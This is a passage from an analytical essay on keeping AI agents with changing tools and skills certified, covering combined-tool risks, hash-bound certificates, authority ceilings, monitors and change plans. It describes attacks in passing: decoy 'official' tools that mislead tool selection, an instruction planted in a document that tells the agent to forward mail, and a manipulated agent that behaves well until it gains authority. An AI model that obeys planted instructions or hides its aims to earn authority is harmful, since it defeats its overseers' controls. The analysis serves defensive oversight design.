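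The approver also has little information about the tools. MCP lets publishers label a tool as, for example, read-only or able to destroy data, but 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* had no such labels. Publishers write the labels themselves, and Chen and colleagues note that the protocol's specification treats them as untrusted.

Approval also takes time. An employee who needs a long document summarized before a meeting may have to wait until the approver is free. If the company requires an answer within minutes, the employee gets the summary, but the approver can do little more than read the tool's name and description.

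### What a twenty-first tool adds

Some old evidence remains valid when an agent gets a new tool. For instance, tests of how its calendar tool handles time zones still hold. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, therefore overgeneralize slightly when they write that changes such as expanded tool access invalidate static evidence. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes recording what each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence that depends on what changed. This is difficult because a new tool can also interact with each of the old ones.

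With 20 tools, the numbers of pairs and of possible subsets are

$$\frac{20\times 19}{2}=190 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$$

If an agent has 20 tools, adding one more creates 20 new pairs, one with each existing tool. It also doubles the number of subsets to 2,097,152, because every old subset can now occur with or without the new tool. If the agent instead installs a server with eight tools, it will have 28 tools, 378 pairs and about 268 million subsets.

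Two tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. If one tool reads files and another sends requests to websites, an agent with both can read a confidential contract and send it to a stranger. An impact analysis that considered only the new tool would miss this risk.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common such pairs are. The researchers took 1,520 skills from ClawHub and kept the 651 that individually had none of ten forbidden combinations of abilities. An automatic scanner flagged 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs, but most of the flags were false alarms. After a human audit of 200 flagged cases, the researchers estimated that about 4% of all the pairs were risky. At that rate, the office agent would have about eight risky pairs among its 190, and the next tool would add 0.8 on average. These figures are rough because office tools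 may differ from ClawHub skills and the estimate assumes that nothing in the agent keeps the skills apart.

Nobody has to test all million subsets separately. Most tools have little to do with one another, so adding a currency converter to a room-booking tool is unlikely to create a new danger. Many dangers also depend only on what the tools can do together. If three of the 20 tools are enough to leak a contract, the full set can leak it too. For dangers like this, one check of the full set against a list of forbidden combinations covers every subset, but it misses any combination that isn't on the list.

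Testing an agent with a larger set of tools doesn't catch every kind of failure that can occur with a smaller set. If someone removes the calendar tool, the agent might try to edit the calendar file from the command line and damage it. In this case the smaller set is riskier, and only testing it would reveal the problem.

There are two good reasons a certifier could give for testing far fewer combinations:

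- Evidence that failures seldom involve more than two or three tools. The certifier could then aim to cover the 190 pairs, or the 1,140 groups of three, and one long test session can cover many of them at once.
- Barriers that stop tools from influencing one another. The certifier could then test the tools separately, much as a smartcard laboratory first establishes that other applications can't interfere with the evaluated one.

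Agents usually lack such barriers, because the output of every tool goes to the same language model, which uses it to choose the next action. Theory also sets no limit on how many tools a failure can involve. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. In the smallest case, two abilities jointly unlock a third. Testing the two agents together would reveal this, but testing tools in pairs would miss a danger that needed one ability from each of three tools.

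Barriers between tools restore much of the premise, but they make the agent less useful. An office agent is useful partly because it can take figures from a spreadsheet, put them in a report and mail the report to a client. If the tools can't pass data to one another, a person has to do the copying.

### Small edits to plain-language skills

Reviewers of smartcards can compare the source code of two versions. Such comparisons help less with agent skills, which are mostly prose. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) studied 84,200 skills on GitHub and found scripts in only 14.6% of them. A reviewer can easily read an edited sentence, but has to predict what a language model will do with it.

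Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured the effects of such edits. In one case, an edit to a note-organizing skill added a line telling the agent to read an index of projects first. The researchers asked 16 models to file a note about marketing strategy in the right project folder. None of the 80 answers mentioned the index with the old version of the skill, but 43 did with the new one. Across 300 probes of this kind, the share of answers that complied with an added rule rose from about 25% to 66%. The new versions often contained other edits as well, but in a separate test on four models, adding just the one line to the old version produced about two thirds of the effect.

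Agents carrying out tasks in a test environment also reacted, though generally less strongly. They took the required action 16 to 36 percentage points more often with the new version. On average, the gain was about half as large when the agents decided for themselves whether to open the skill, as they do in real products.

These results show that a short edit can have a strong effect, but they don't show that the effect usually spreads to other requests. When requests didn't call for the new rule, models applied it only 2 to 6 points more often than before. Revisions that changed only prose or examples changed compliance with the existing rules by less than 2 points. A reviewer with little time could therefore reasonably start with added and deleted rules. These are common, since 55% of the revisions changed a rule or procedure. However, the researchers looked for the effects a rule was meant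 to have, so they could have missed unintended effects on other tasks.

An edit can affect many more tasks if it changes when the agent loads the skill. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the developers of a design skill added words about visualization to the description of when to use it. The agent then becomes more likely to load the skill, with all its rules, for charts and diagrams.

The author's account of an edit is also an unreliable guide to its effect. Huang and colleagues used two automatic scanners to examine 876 edits meant to improve security. One scanner reported fewer serious risks after 15% of the edits and more after 12.5%. The other reported fewer after 11% and more after 7%. Scanners make mistakes and may have missed real improvements, but the figures are a reason not to accept an impact analysis just because its author meant well.

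*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no analysis tool can determine for every agent whether it will ever do harm. The proof uses an agent that starts a harmless program and, when that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will do harm requires knowing whether the first program finishes, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem showed that no general method can answer this for every program. If memory and running time are limited, the question can be answered in principle, but finding the answer can take an impractical amount of computation.

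The title overstates the result. The proof rules out a method that works for every agent with access to a general-purpose computer, but it doesn't rule out a convincing argument about one agent with a few simple tools. For the office agent, the proof is a reason to treat a request for a command line much more cautiously than one for a currency converter.

The company can always retest the whole agent after each change. That is closer to re-evaluation than to maintenance, and it requires the repeated testing that impact analysis was meant to avoid.

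### Describing future tools

A change plan for the office agent could easily cover a new version of the calendar tool. The company would describe the update, rerun its meeting and time zone tests, and set a pass mark. It can't do this for a tool that nobody has written yet. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, which is more than 11,000 a month.

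The company can describe a class of tools. Its plan might allow any document converter that runs on the company's computers, has no network access and converts 50 sample files correctly. Such a plan resembles the X-ray company's plan to accept images from new scanners, and it would probably work for narrow, repetitive jobs. Someone would still have to verify that each converter has no network access, because its description might be wrong.

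Pass marks are harder to set for broader jobs. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) points out that goals such as "use tools safely" are incomplete and depend on context, while ordinary software tests need explicit requirements. Skills often provide no standard either. Only 35.2% of those Huang and colleagues studied include steps for checking the result, so a tester may have to decide what a correct result is.

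Restricting the plan to known classes of tools excludes unexpected ones, and being able to add those is a large part of why an agent has an open toolset. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* that connecting a medical agent to a new specialist model or data archive often helps more than another round of training. This is their judgement about the field, not a measurement. If they are right, a closed toolset could be worse for a hospital than a slightly outdated model.

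### Keeping the purpose fixed

Suppose an employee asks the office agent to sort out a reimbursement, and the agent installs a payment tool to finish the job. The agent was approved to prepare expense claims, but it now moves money, and the certifier never tested whether it pays the right person. FDA would probably call a comparable change in a medical device a new intended use.

If the approval describes the agent's purpose only as "helping with office work", adding a payment tool doesn't change that purpose, because the phrase covers payments as well as mail. The assumption that the purpose stays the same then holds, but it rules out almost no changes. A more useful description would limit the agent to answering mail, arranging meetings and preparing expense claims for a person to pay. The payment tool would then fall outside the approved purpose, however well it worked.

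The company has more control over this premise than over the others. Only the company and the certifier can change what the agent is authorized to do, even though a publisher can change its abilities. The company also needs a way to stop actions outside the agent's authorized purpose, since the agent may not recognize them. If that purpose is narrow, the agent will sometimes refuse employees' sensible requests because nobody thought to include them.

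### How often tools and skills change

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the official MCP registry for 89 days, up to July 28, 2026. About 75% of the entries never changed. Of the entries present at the start of a 30-day period, 11.9% changed within it. The busiest 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes, and new servers changed several times as often in their first week as in their tenth.

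In Kraishan's August 2026 census, 21% of all servers had changed their description, software packages or address between versions, close to the 25% in Bharti's data. Kraishan's headline figure is 51.1% because it excludes servers with only one version, which make up most of the registry and had no chance to change between versions. Kraishan also classes 40.6% of the multi-version servers as having changed "silently", but many of those changes were rewritten descriptions, which may be only minor improvements in wording.

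Skills follow a similar pattern. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that most software-engineering skills on ClawHub had never been updated after release, while one had reached 72 versions. In Wang, Zhao and colleagues' sample, at least 40% of skill files had been revised, typically less than three days after the previous version. Huang and colleagues found that 83% of successive changes came within a week of each other, but they excluded skills with three or fewer recorded changes, so the figure describes only the active minority.

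All these figures come from registry entries and files. They miss changes a publisher makes only on its own server, and they include edits that don't affect behavior.

For the office agent, suppose that the 20 tools come from 20 servers and that each has an 11.9% chance of changing in a month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one changes is

$$1-(1-0.119)^{20}\approx 92\%$$

On average, 2.4 of them would change. If the tools came from only three servers, the chance would fall to about 32%. Both figures would probably be lower for a company that chose older, established servers.

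One employee could review two or three changed entries a month. An outside certifier would struggle to keep up, because even BSI's fast track took nearly four months to cover an update to one firewall. In Bharti's data, 19% of entries changed within 89 days. At that rate, about four of the 20 servers would change in that time, so the certifier would be deciding on a toolset that no longer existed. New installations add to the work, but the company can limit how many it allows.

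During Bharti's study, the official public registry grew by about 174 servers a day, and by the end publishers were also rewriting about 39 descriptions a day. Someone reviewing the whole registry can't save much work by watching only the servers that changed before. Rechecking the 5% with the most past changes would have caught only about a fifth of the existing servers whose descriptions changed next.

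With a closed registry, the company using the agent, or a vendor it pays, reviews a few hundred tools, keeps its own copies and lets the agent install only those. This makes it possible to list the tools, know about each change and keep up with reviews. Employees have fewer tools to choose from and wait longer for new ones, and someone has to pay the reviewers.

### Which premises survive

Two premises fail outright for an agent that can install anything it finds. Nobody can reliably judge an unfamiliar tool's effect from the tool and the old test results, or describe and write tests for tools that don't exist yet. Isolation and narrow classes of permitted tools partly restore both premises, but only by making the toolset less open.

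The company can design its system so that it again has an exact list of everything that runs on its own computers and timely notice when any of it changes. Design can't do this for remote tools, so for those the company needs a commitment from the publisher, a copy it can run itself, or a different tool.

The assumption of a fixed purpose holds if the company defines the purpose narrowly and enforces it. Changes also come slowly enough for the company's own reviewer to keep up, but too fast for a certifier that takes months over each decision. Even with enough time, the reviewer still has the harder problem of working out what a new tool will do in combination with the other 20.

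## Proposals for tying an agent's approval to its tools

An agent that gains a tool normally keeps its old credentials, the digital proofs of identity and permission that other systems check before granting it access. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, calls this silent capability escalation. In one of Zhou's examples, an agent certified to generate code and run unit tests installs a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Every system that accepted the agent's credentials before still accepts them, because none of them checks its tools.

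Several researchers have proposed approvals that depend on an agent's toolset. Their proposals resemble older certification mechanisms: binding a certificate to one configuration, analysing the impact of a change, and approving a plan of changes in advance.

### Certificates that stop working when the toolset changes

Zhou's certificate lists the agent's language model and every tool the agent may use. Each tool's entry gives its name, version, permissions and hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if any character in the file changes. The certificate also contains one hash of the whole list, and the issuer signs it.

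Whenever the agent asks for access to something, a program outside the agent makes four checks:

1. It verifies the signatures, from the agent's certificate back to an issuer it trusts.
2. It computes the hash again from the tools the agent has at that moment and compares the result with the certificate.
3. It checks that the request is within the limits set for this agent.
4. It checks that nobody has revoked the certificate.

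If the hashes differ, the program refuses access. The office agent would lose access to the company's mail and calendar as soon as it installed a twenty-first tool, and would regain it only when someone authorized the new set. Conversations and remembered preferences don't affect the hash.

This is configuration binding, as in a Common Criteria certificate, but with enforcement: an agent that leaves its certified configuration stops working.

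Zhou tested the idea on a research assistant made of five agents. In 90 normal runs, the checks raised no false alarms and took only about 10 milliseconds of a one-minute run. Zhou then staged seven attacks, including an unlisted tool, a tool whose code had been replaced under the same name, and a substituted model. The system caught six during the run and the seventh afterwards, while OAuth, a common standard for granting access, caught none. The tests show that the checks work on the kinds of change they were designed to find.

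The hash covers a tool's source code if the code is available. For a closed-source tool, it covers only the public description (the name, the version and the format of the requests the tool accepts). If the publisher of a remote mail-sorting tool rewrites it to also copy messages to another company, but leaves the description unchanged, the hash still matches and the certificate remains valid. The hash is therefore weakest for remote tools, which the company most needs it for because it can't inspect or pin them.

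Zhou proposes replaying recorded requests and comparing the new outputs with the old ones. If 50 replays all match, one can be 99% confident that at most 8.9% of similar requests would produce a noticeably different output. With 200 matching replays, the figure falls to 2.3%. But replay requires repeatable outputs. Zhou asked nine models the same questions repeatedly, with randomness turned down as far as possible, and scored the similarity of each model's answers from 0 to 1. The averages ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Some tools, such as one that fetches the day's news, should also give a different answer each time.

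Frequent updates are another difficulty. Zhou estimates that ten tools with weekly updates would require about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking less than a tenth of a millisecond. That estimate covers only the signing, and most of the work is deciding whether to sign. Zhou also suggests entries that accept a range of versions, and certificates that renew automatically. Both would let the agent run versions that nobody had examined, which conflicts with Zhou's requirement that a person or organization explicitly authorize any change.

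### Changes that leave the list intact

A tool can gain power in an update and still accept all the old requests. For example, the meeting tool might gain an optional field for inviting people from outside the company. *SchemaCaps* (2026) describes a permission tied to a hash of the tool's input format. The company's own software lists the harmless fields, ignores the publisher's labels, and treats any unlisted field as one that could widen the agent's authority. This would catch the new invitation field, but not a change in the tool's behavior that leaves its input format the same.

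The agent can also acquire resources other than tools, such as accounts and credentials. If it has a web browser, it could open an account with a file-sharing service and gain a new place to send files without any change to its tools. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes a separate authorization decision for each new account or credential, made after the provider creates it and before the agent can use it.

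A skill can fail even when nobody has edited it, because a service it relies on has changed its web address or introduced a new way to log in. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) presents SkillGuard, a program that extracts a skill's assumptions about the outside world and checks whether they still hold. In a study of 49 real skills, about 86% of the problems it reported were genuine, by a conservative count. That figure doesn't show how many problems SkillGuard missed.

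After an accident, investigators also need to know which version of a skill the agent used. According to *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026), the published log formats of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex identified a skill but not its revision. An investigator with only those logs couldn't tell whether the agent had followed the certified version.

### Testing how an agent chooses its tools

Even a complete and accurate list of tools doesn't show whether the agent picks the right one. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) presents LLMCert-T, a method for measuring how often the agent chooses correctly when outsiders can add misleading tools.

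Agents with many tools usually choose in two steps. A search program shortlists tools, and the language model picks one after reading their names and descriptions. In the main experiments, the search program shortlisted ten tools from a pool of about 300. For each trial, the researchers gave the agent a request and added five new tools to the pool. After the agent chose, another language model used that choice to write five replacements designed to be more tempting. This continued for up to ten rounds, and the trial counted as a success only if the agent chose correctly every time. From 1,000 trials, the researchers calculated a 95% upper bound on the success rate.

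Four small open-weight models chose the right tool 71% to 77% of the time when no tools were added. When the added tools looked relevant and authoritative but didn't do the job, the upper bound on that rate fell to about 20%. It fell about as far when near-duplicates crowded the right tool off the shortlist. In one trial, an agent that had to book a meeting room chose "TimeBridge Pro [official]", which has no booking function, in nine of ten rounds.

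Part of this fall comes from the scoring, since getting ten choices right in a row is harder than getting one right. After one round, which is a fairer comparison, the bound for one of the models was still much lower, at 50% against 81% with no added tools. The models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, though, so these results are weak evidence about the much stronger models now available.

None of five defences raised the bound above 50% in the two hardest tests. Guaranteeing the right tool a place on the shortlist raised the bound from 20% to 43% in the test with authoritative-looking tools. Yeon and colleagues conclude that curating the pool isn't enough, but their experiment left the misleading tools on the shortlist, whereas a well-run closed registry would have excluded them.

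The certificate is more useful for rejecting an agent than for approving one. An upper bound of 20% on the success rate is strong evidence that the agent is unreliable under those conditions, but an upper bound of 98% would not by itself show that it is reliable, because the true rate could be much lower. To approve an agent, a certifier would need a lower bound, which it could calculate from the same trials. That bound would still apply only to misleading tools of the kind the trials included.

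### Deciding when to certify again

The bound also applies only to the pool of tools that the researchers tested. To see how much growth matters, they enlarged one pool from 300 to 1,300 tools by adding harmless ones, and ran the tests again:

| Test | Upper bound with 300 tools | Upper bound with 1,300 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative-looking tools that don't do the job | 19% | 17% |
| Near-duplicates of the right tool | 22% | 19% |

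The researchers describe this as gradual decline, which is fair, but differences this small could be partly chance, and the success rate was already so low that it had little room to fall. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if some of the 1,000 additions were harmful.

A full test takes about three and a half hours on four high-end graphics processors, which is too long to repeat for every change in a busy registry. Yeon and colleagues therefore suggest a two-stage audit:

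1. A program draws up shortlists for a fixed set of requests before and after the update. It measures how much the shortlists differ and how often the right tool has dropped out.
2. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the company runs the full test again.

The difference between two shortlists is the share of their tools that appear on only one of them. If two shortlists of ten have eight tools in common, they contain 12 different tools. Four of those appear on only one shortlist, so the difference is 4/12, or about 33%.

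The audit resembles Common Criteria's impact analysis, except that it relies on a measurement instead of the developer's argument that a change is minor. It is quick, and the company can't change the result by arguing. However, the audit examines only the shortlists. If a publisher adds "[official]" to a tool's description, the agent may choose the tool more often even though it appears on the same shortlists. If the publisher changes only the code, the audit won't detect it. Yeon and colleagues don't propose a specific limit or test how many harmful updates the audit would miss.

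The program should compare each pool with the one originally certified, as in Japan's Common Criteria scheme, so that small changes don't add up unnoticed. The screen would mainly be useful to the office agent when it searches the public registry, since a language model can probably read the descriptions of 20 installed tools without a shortlist.

### A ceiling that good performance cannot raise

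Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that a permission should not be bound to a list of tools. A harmless update changes the list and ends the permission. But the permission remains valid when a programming agent goes from testing code to publishing it, even though the agent can then do far more damage with the same tools.

In their model, a user who authorizes an agent fixes three things:

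- a ceiling, which is the set of all effects the agent may ever have under this permission
- the part of the ceiling that the agent may use at the start, called its active authority
- the kinds of change that the permission survives

Suppose the office agent's ceiling includes reading mail, writing drafts, preparing expense claims and sending messages within the company. At first it may do everything except send. If its drafts turn out well, the system may let it send internal messages, and it can withdraw that right at any time without evidence. The agent can't earn the right to pay a claim or write to outsiders, however good its record, because neither is under the ceiling. Only a new grant from the user can change that. In symbols, if $B$ is the ceiling and the system proposes authority $P^{\text{prop}}$, the agent gets only the part that lies inside both:

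$$P=P^{\text{prop}}\cap B$$

The list of permitted changes works independently of the ceiling. Suppose the list includes updates to the calendar tool but not a switch to another company's language model. The switch then suspends the permission, even if the agent would stay within the ceiling, because the user never agreed to that model.

Zhang and Zhang identify six kinds of change that a monitor should watch for. They concern the model and its instructions, the tools and credentials, work passed to other agents, the stage of the task, outside content that the agent stores as lasting guidance, and the safety mechanisms.

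They also prove that no such change can take the agent above the ceiling if certain assumptions hold. Every effect that actually occurs must be among those the agent requested, every request must be within its active authority, and its active authority is always within the ceiling:

$$\text{actual effects}\subseteq\text{requested effects}\subseteq P\subseteq B$$

The logic is simple, so the assumptions matter more than the proof. The monitor has to control every relevant action and be out of the agent's reach, and an agent that delegates work may not pass on more authority than it has. Ensuring that a request matches its actual effect is harder. In the researchers' counterexample, the monitor allows an agent to run a permitted test, but someone has reconfigured the test program to send its output to an outside server. The mail sorter that secretly copies messages would get around the ceiling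 in a similar way, unless the company kept messages from reaching that tool.

The agent's record is weak evidence for security because the agent helps to produce it. A manipulated agent could behave well until it had earned the authority it wanted. Zhang and Zhang therefore use the record only to make ordinary mistakes less likely, and assume that an attacker could gain all the authority the ceiling allows. If a company wants a tighter guarantee, it needs evidence the agent can't produce itself, such as an outside audit or a person's signature. They also recommend that unused rights lapse, since the agent's authority would otherwise tend to grow.

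The ceiling limits individual effects but not combinations of them, so an agent allowed to read a confidential contract and write to a colleague could still disclose the contract.

This proposal is closest to a plan approved in advance. An FDA change plan lists the changes a maker may make and keeps the device's intended use fixed, much as the grant lists permitted changes and keeps the ceiling fixed. But FDA also reviews how the maker will test each change, while Zhang and Zhang leave the evidence rule and the height of the ceiling to whoever sets up the system. They have not yet run any experiments. They suggest measuring how often harmless changes would suspend an agent, because that rate would largely determine whether the scheme is practical for companies.

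### Skills that stay fixed during a session

A signature on a skill shows who endorsed it, but not what it does. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that an unexamined skill should therefore need a person's approval for every action that the system can't undo, such as sending an email. People who have to approve everything soon stop reading the requests, so Metere wants to reduce their number by verifying skills beforehand:

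| Level | What supports it | Irreversible actions that need a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | All of them |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within a list of abilities | Those outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents that try to do damage | Those outside the list |
| Formal | A computer-checked proof | Those outside the list |

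Metere describes the formal level as aspirational. At the tested and formal levels, the system also compares its records with what has changed and ends the session if they don't match.

The company sets each skill's level before a session starts, and the skill is then frozen. If the agent tries to edit a skill, that counts as an irreversible action that someone must approve. An approved edit creates a new skill, which must be verified again before the next session. This combines configuration binding with re-evaluation after a change. The agent also can't load a new skill without a restart, so an employee who needed one to summarize a document before a meeting would have to interrupt the session.

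Metere tested the comparison of records in 27,000 simulated runs. The comparison passed every clean run and flagged every run with one of four planted faults, such as a change without approval or an action on the wrong file. By definition, it should catch exactly these faults, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

In another experiment, language models wrote 9,724 messages, about half of them intended as attacks. Metere's system blocked 76% of the attacks. With an additional monitor, it blocked 80% of the attacks and 0.6% of the legitimate messages. Metere reports that the system caught every properly formed attack, and that the ones it missed were those the models had failed to make harmful.

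The comparison covers the action and its target but not the content. If someone approves an email to a client and the agent attaches another client's contract, the records still match. Freezing a skill also doesn't freeze the services it calls, which is the problem SkillGuard addresses.

A less strict option, used in *EvoAgent* (2026), lets the agent propose a change to a skill but not write it directly. The system keeps one previous version so that the user can undo the change. After two bad edits in a row, though, the last good version would be gone. Undoing an edit also doesn't recall the emails that the agent sent because of it.

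### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes certifying how independently an agent acts. Its five levels correspond to the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work. At successively higher levels, the user is a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer, who can only watch or switch the agent off.

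A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of instructions, set of tools and environment. The developer would give an independent body the agent and a written case that it stays at or below that level. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

A new tool can invalidate the certificate. For example, an agent that gains the ability to alter a database should ask permission in new situations, and nobody has tested whether it does. The developer would then repeat the procedure with the updated agent and case. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster route for minor updates, which closely resembles Common Criteria's division between maintenance and re-evaluation. But they don't define a minor update, so the certifier would have to decide which updates qualify, with less guidance than Common Criteria certifiers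 have.

Nobody has tried the scheme, and the proposed method for measuring autonomy doesn't quite fit its purpose. The evaluator first lets the agent work alone, then gradually adds help until the agent completes its tasks. This finds the least help the agent needs. A certificate that sets a maximum level of autonomy would instead need tests of whether the agent ever acts without asking when it should ask. Even an agent that always asks can choose the wrong tool or misread a contract, so the certificate would have to accompany other evidence about the toolset.

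### A change plan for the office agent

The following plan is an illustration that no certifier has approved, and its limits are chosen to make the arithmetic clear. It borrows hashes from Zhou and a ceiling from Zhang and Zhang. As in FDA's change plans, the company and the certifier would agree on changes and tests beforehand. The certifier would approve the plan together with the agent and its first 20 tools, and the company would carry out the plan.

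The ceiling allows the agent to answer mail, arrange meetings and prepare expense claims for a person to pay. A program that the agent can't alter enforces this ceiling and also blocks confidential files from leaving the company. Below the ceiling, the plan sorts changes as follows:

| How the change gets in | Which changes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically | Local tools that only convert a file the agent hands them | No access to the network or to other files, and a recorded hash |
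| After tests | New skills, tools that read mail or calendars, and new versions of local tools, all without new permissions for the agent | 300 trials without a serious error, and no forbidden combination in the full toolset |
| Only after re-evaluation | Remote tools, command lines, tools that delete records or send data outside the company, a new language model, and changes to the enforcement program | The certifier examines the changed agent |

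The company sorts a tool by what its computers let the tool do, not by the publisher's description. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval or a new set of permissions whenever an agent gains a tool, a tool's input format changes, or the agent delegates work to another agent. The automatic category relies on giving the new tool very narrow permissions. The tool could still cause harm, because a converted document could contain a planted instruction to forward the mail. The ceiling has to limit the damage if the agent follows that instruction.

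A new language model is in the strictest category because it can change how the agent uses every tool. *Recursive Governance* (2026) has a similar rule: an agent with a new model version is suspended until it passes validation again, with no exceptions for agents in the top two tiers. The company would need a fixed version of the model from its supplier to avoid an unexpected suspension.

Suppose an employee asks for a skill that summarizes contracts. A skill contains instructions that the model follows, so it needs tests even if it has no access to the network. The company draws 300 contracts at random from those its staff have handled and has the agent summarize each one. A serious error might be leaving out a payment deadline. If the skill's true error rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at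 which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the skill makes a serious error in fewer than about 1% of such contracts. Zhou uses the same formula for replays. The formula would not hold if the company tested 30 contracts ten times each, because the repeated trials wouldn't be independent.

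The test is strict enough to reject some good skills. A skill with a true error rate of 0.1% would make at least one error in 300 trials about 26% of the time. The company also can't retry a failed skill until it passes, because that would invalidate the bound. Someone also has to judge the summaries. In the tool-selection experiments, the automatic judge disagreed with people on 14 of 200 outcomes. A judge with a similar error rate would flag some good summaries, which a person could recheck, but the errors it missed would make the bound too optimistic.

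Passing each tool separately is not enough. Suppose the agent's month-end expense report comes to depend on ten new tools, and the plan allows each one to add one percentage point of failures. If the failures never coincide, together they add

$$10\times 1=10\text{ percentage points}$$

If the failures are independent, the figure drops slightly to $1-0.99^{10}\approx 9.6\%$. Either way, a report that used to be dependable could now go wrong about one time in ten, even though every tool passed its test. Interactions between the tools could raise the failure rate further, since testing each tool separately doesn't cover them.

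Statisticians who study medical software call this kind of slow decline bio-creep. In the simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), it occurred regularly when the approval policy did not guarantee a limit on errors. Policies that controlled the error rate across the whole series of updates limited bio-creep while still approving most of the useful changes.

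The plan therefore needs a limit on the whole agent's rate of serious errors. After every five admissions, including automatic ones, the company tests the whole agent on 300 fresh tasks from its ordinary work. The 95% upper bound on the serious error rate must stay below 3%, however many tools the agent has gained. With three serious errors, the bound is about 2.6% and the agent passes. With four, the bound is just over 3%, and the company must return to the last toolset that passed and stop admitting tools until the certifier has examined the agent.

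Repeating this test many times raises the risk that a bad agent passes by luck. Statistical corrections exist, but *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such methods control errors only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. An office's work changes during the year, so the result of a June test on meeting requests and routine mail may not hold in December, when staff send in a year's worth of late expense claims. The company should also repeat the whole-agent test when the work changes, even if the toolset hasn't.
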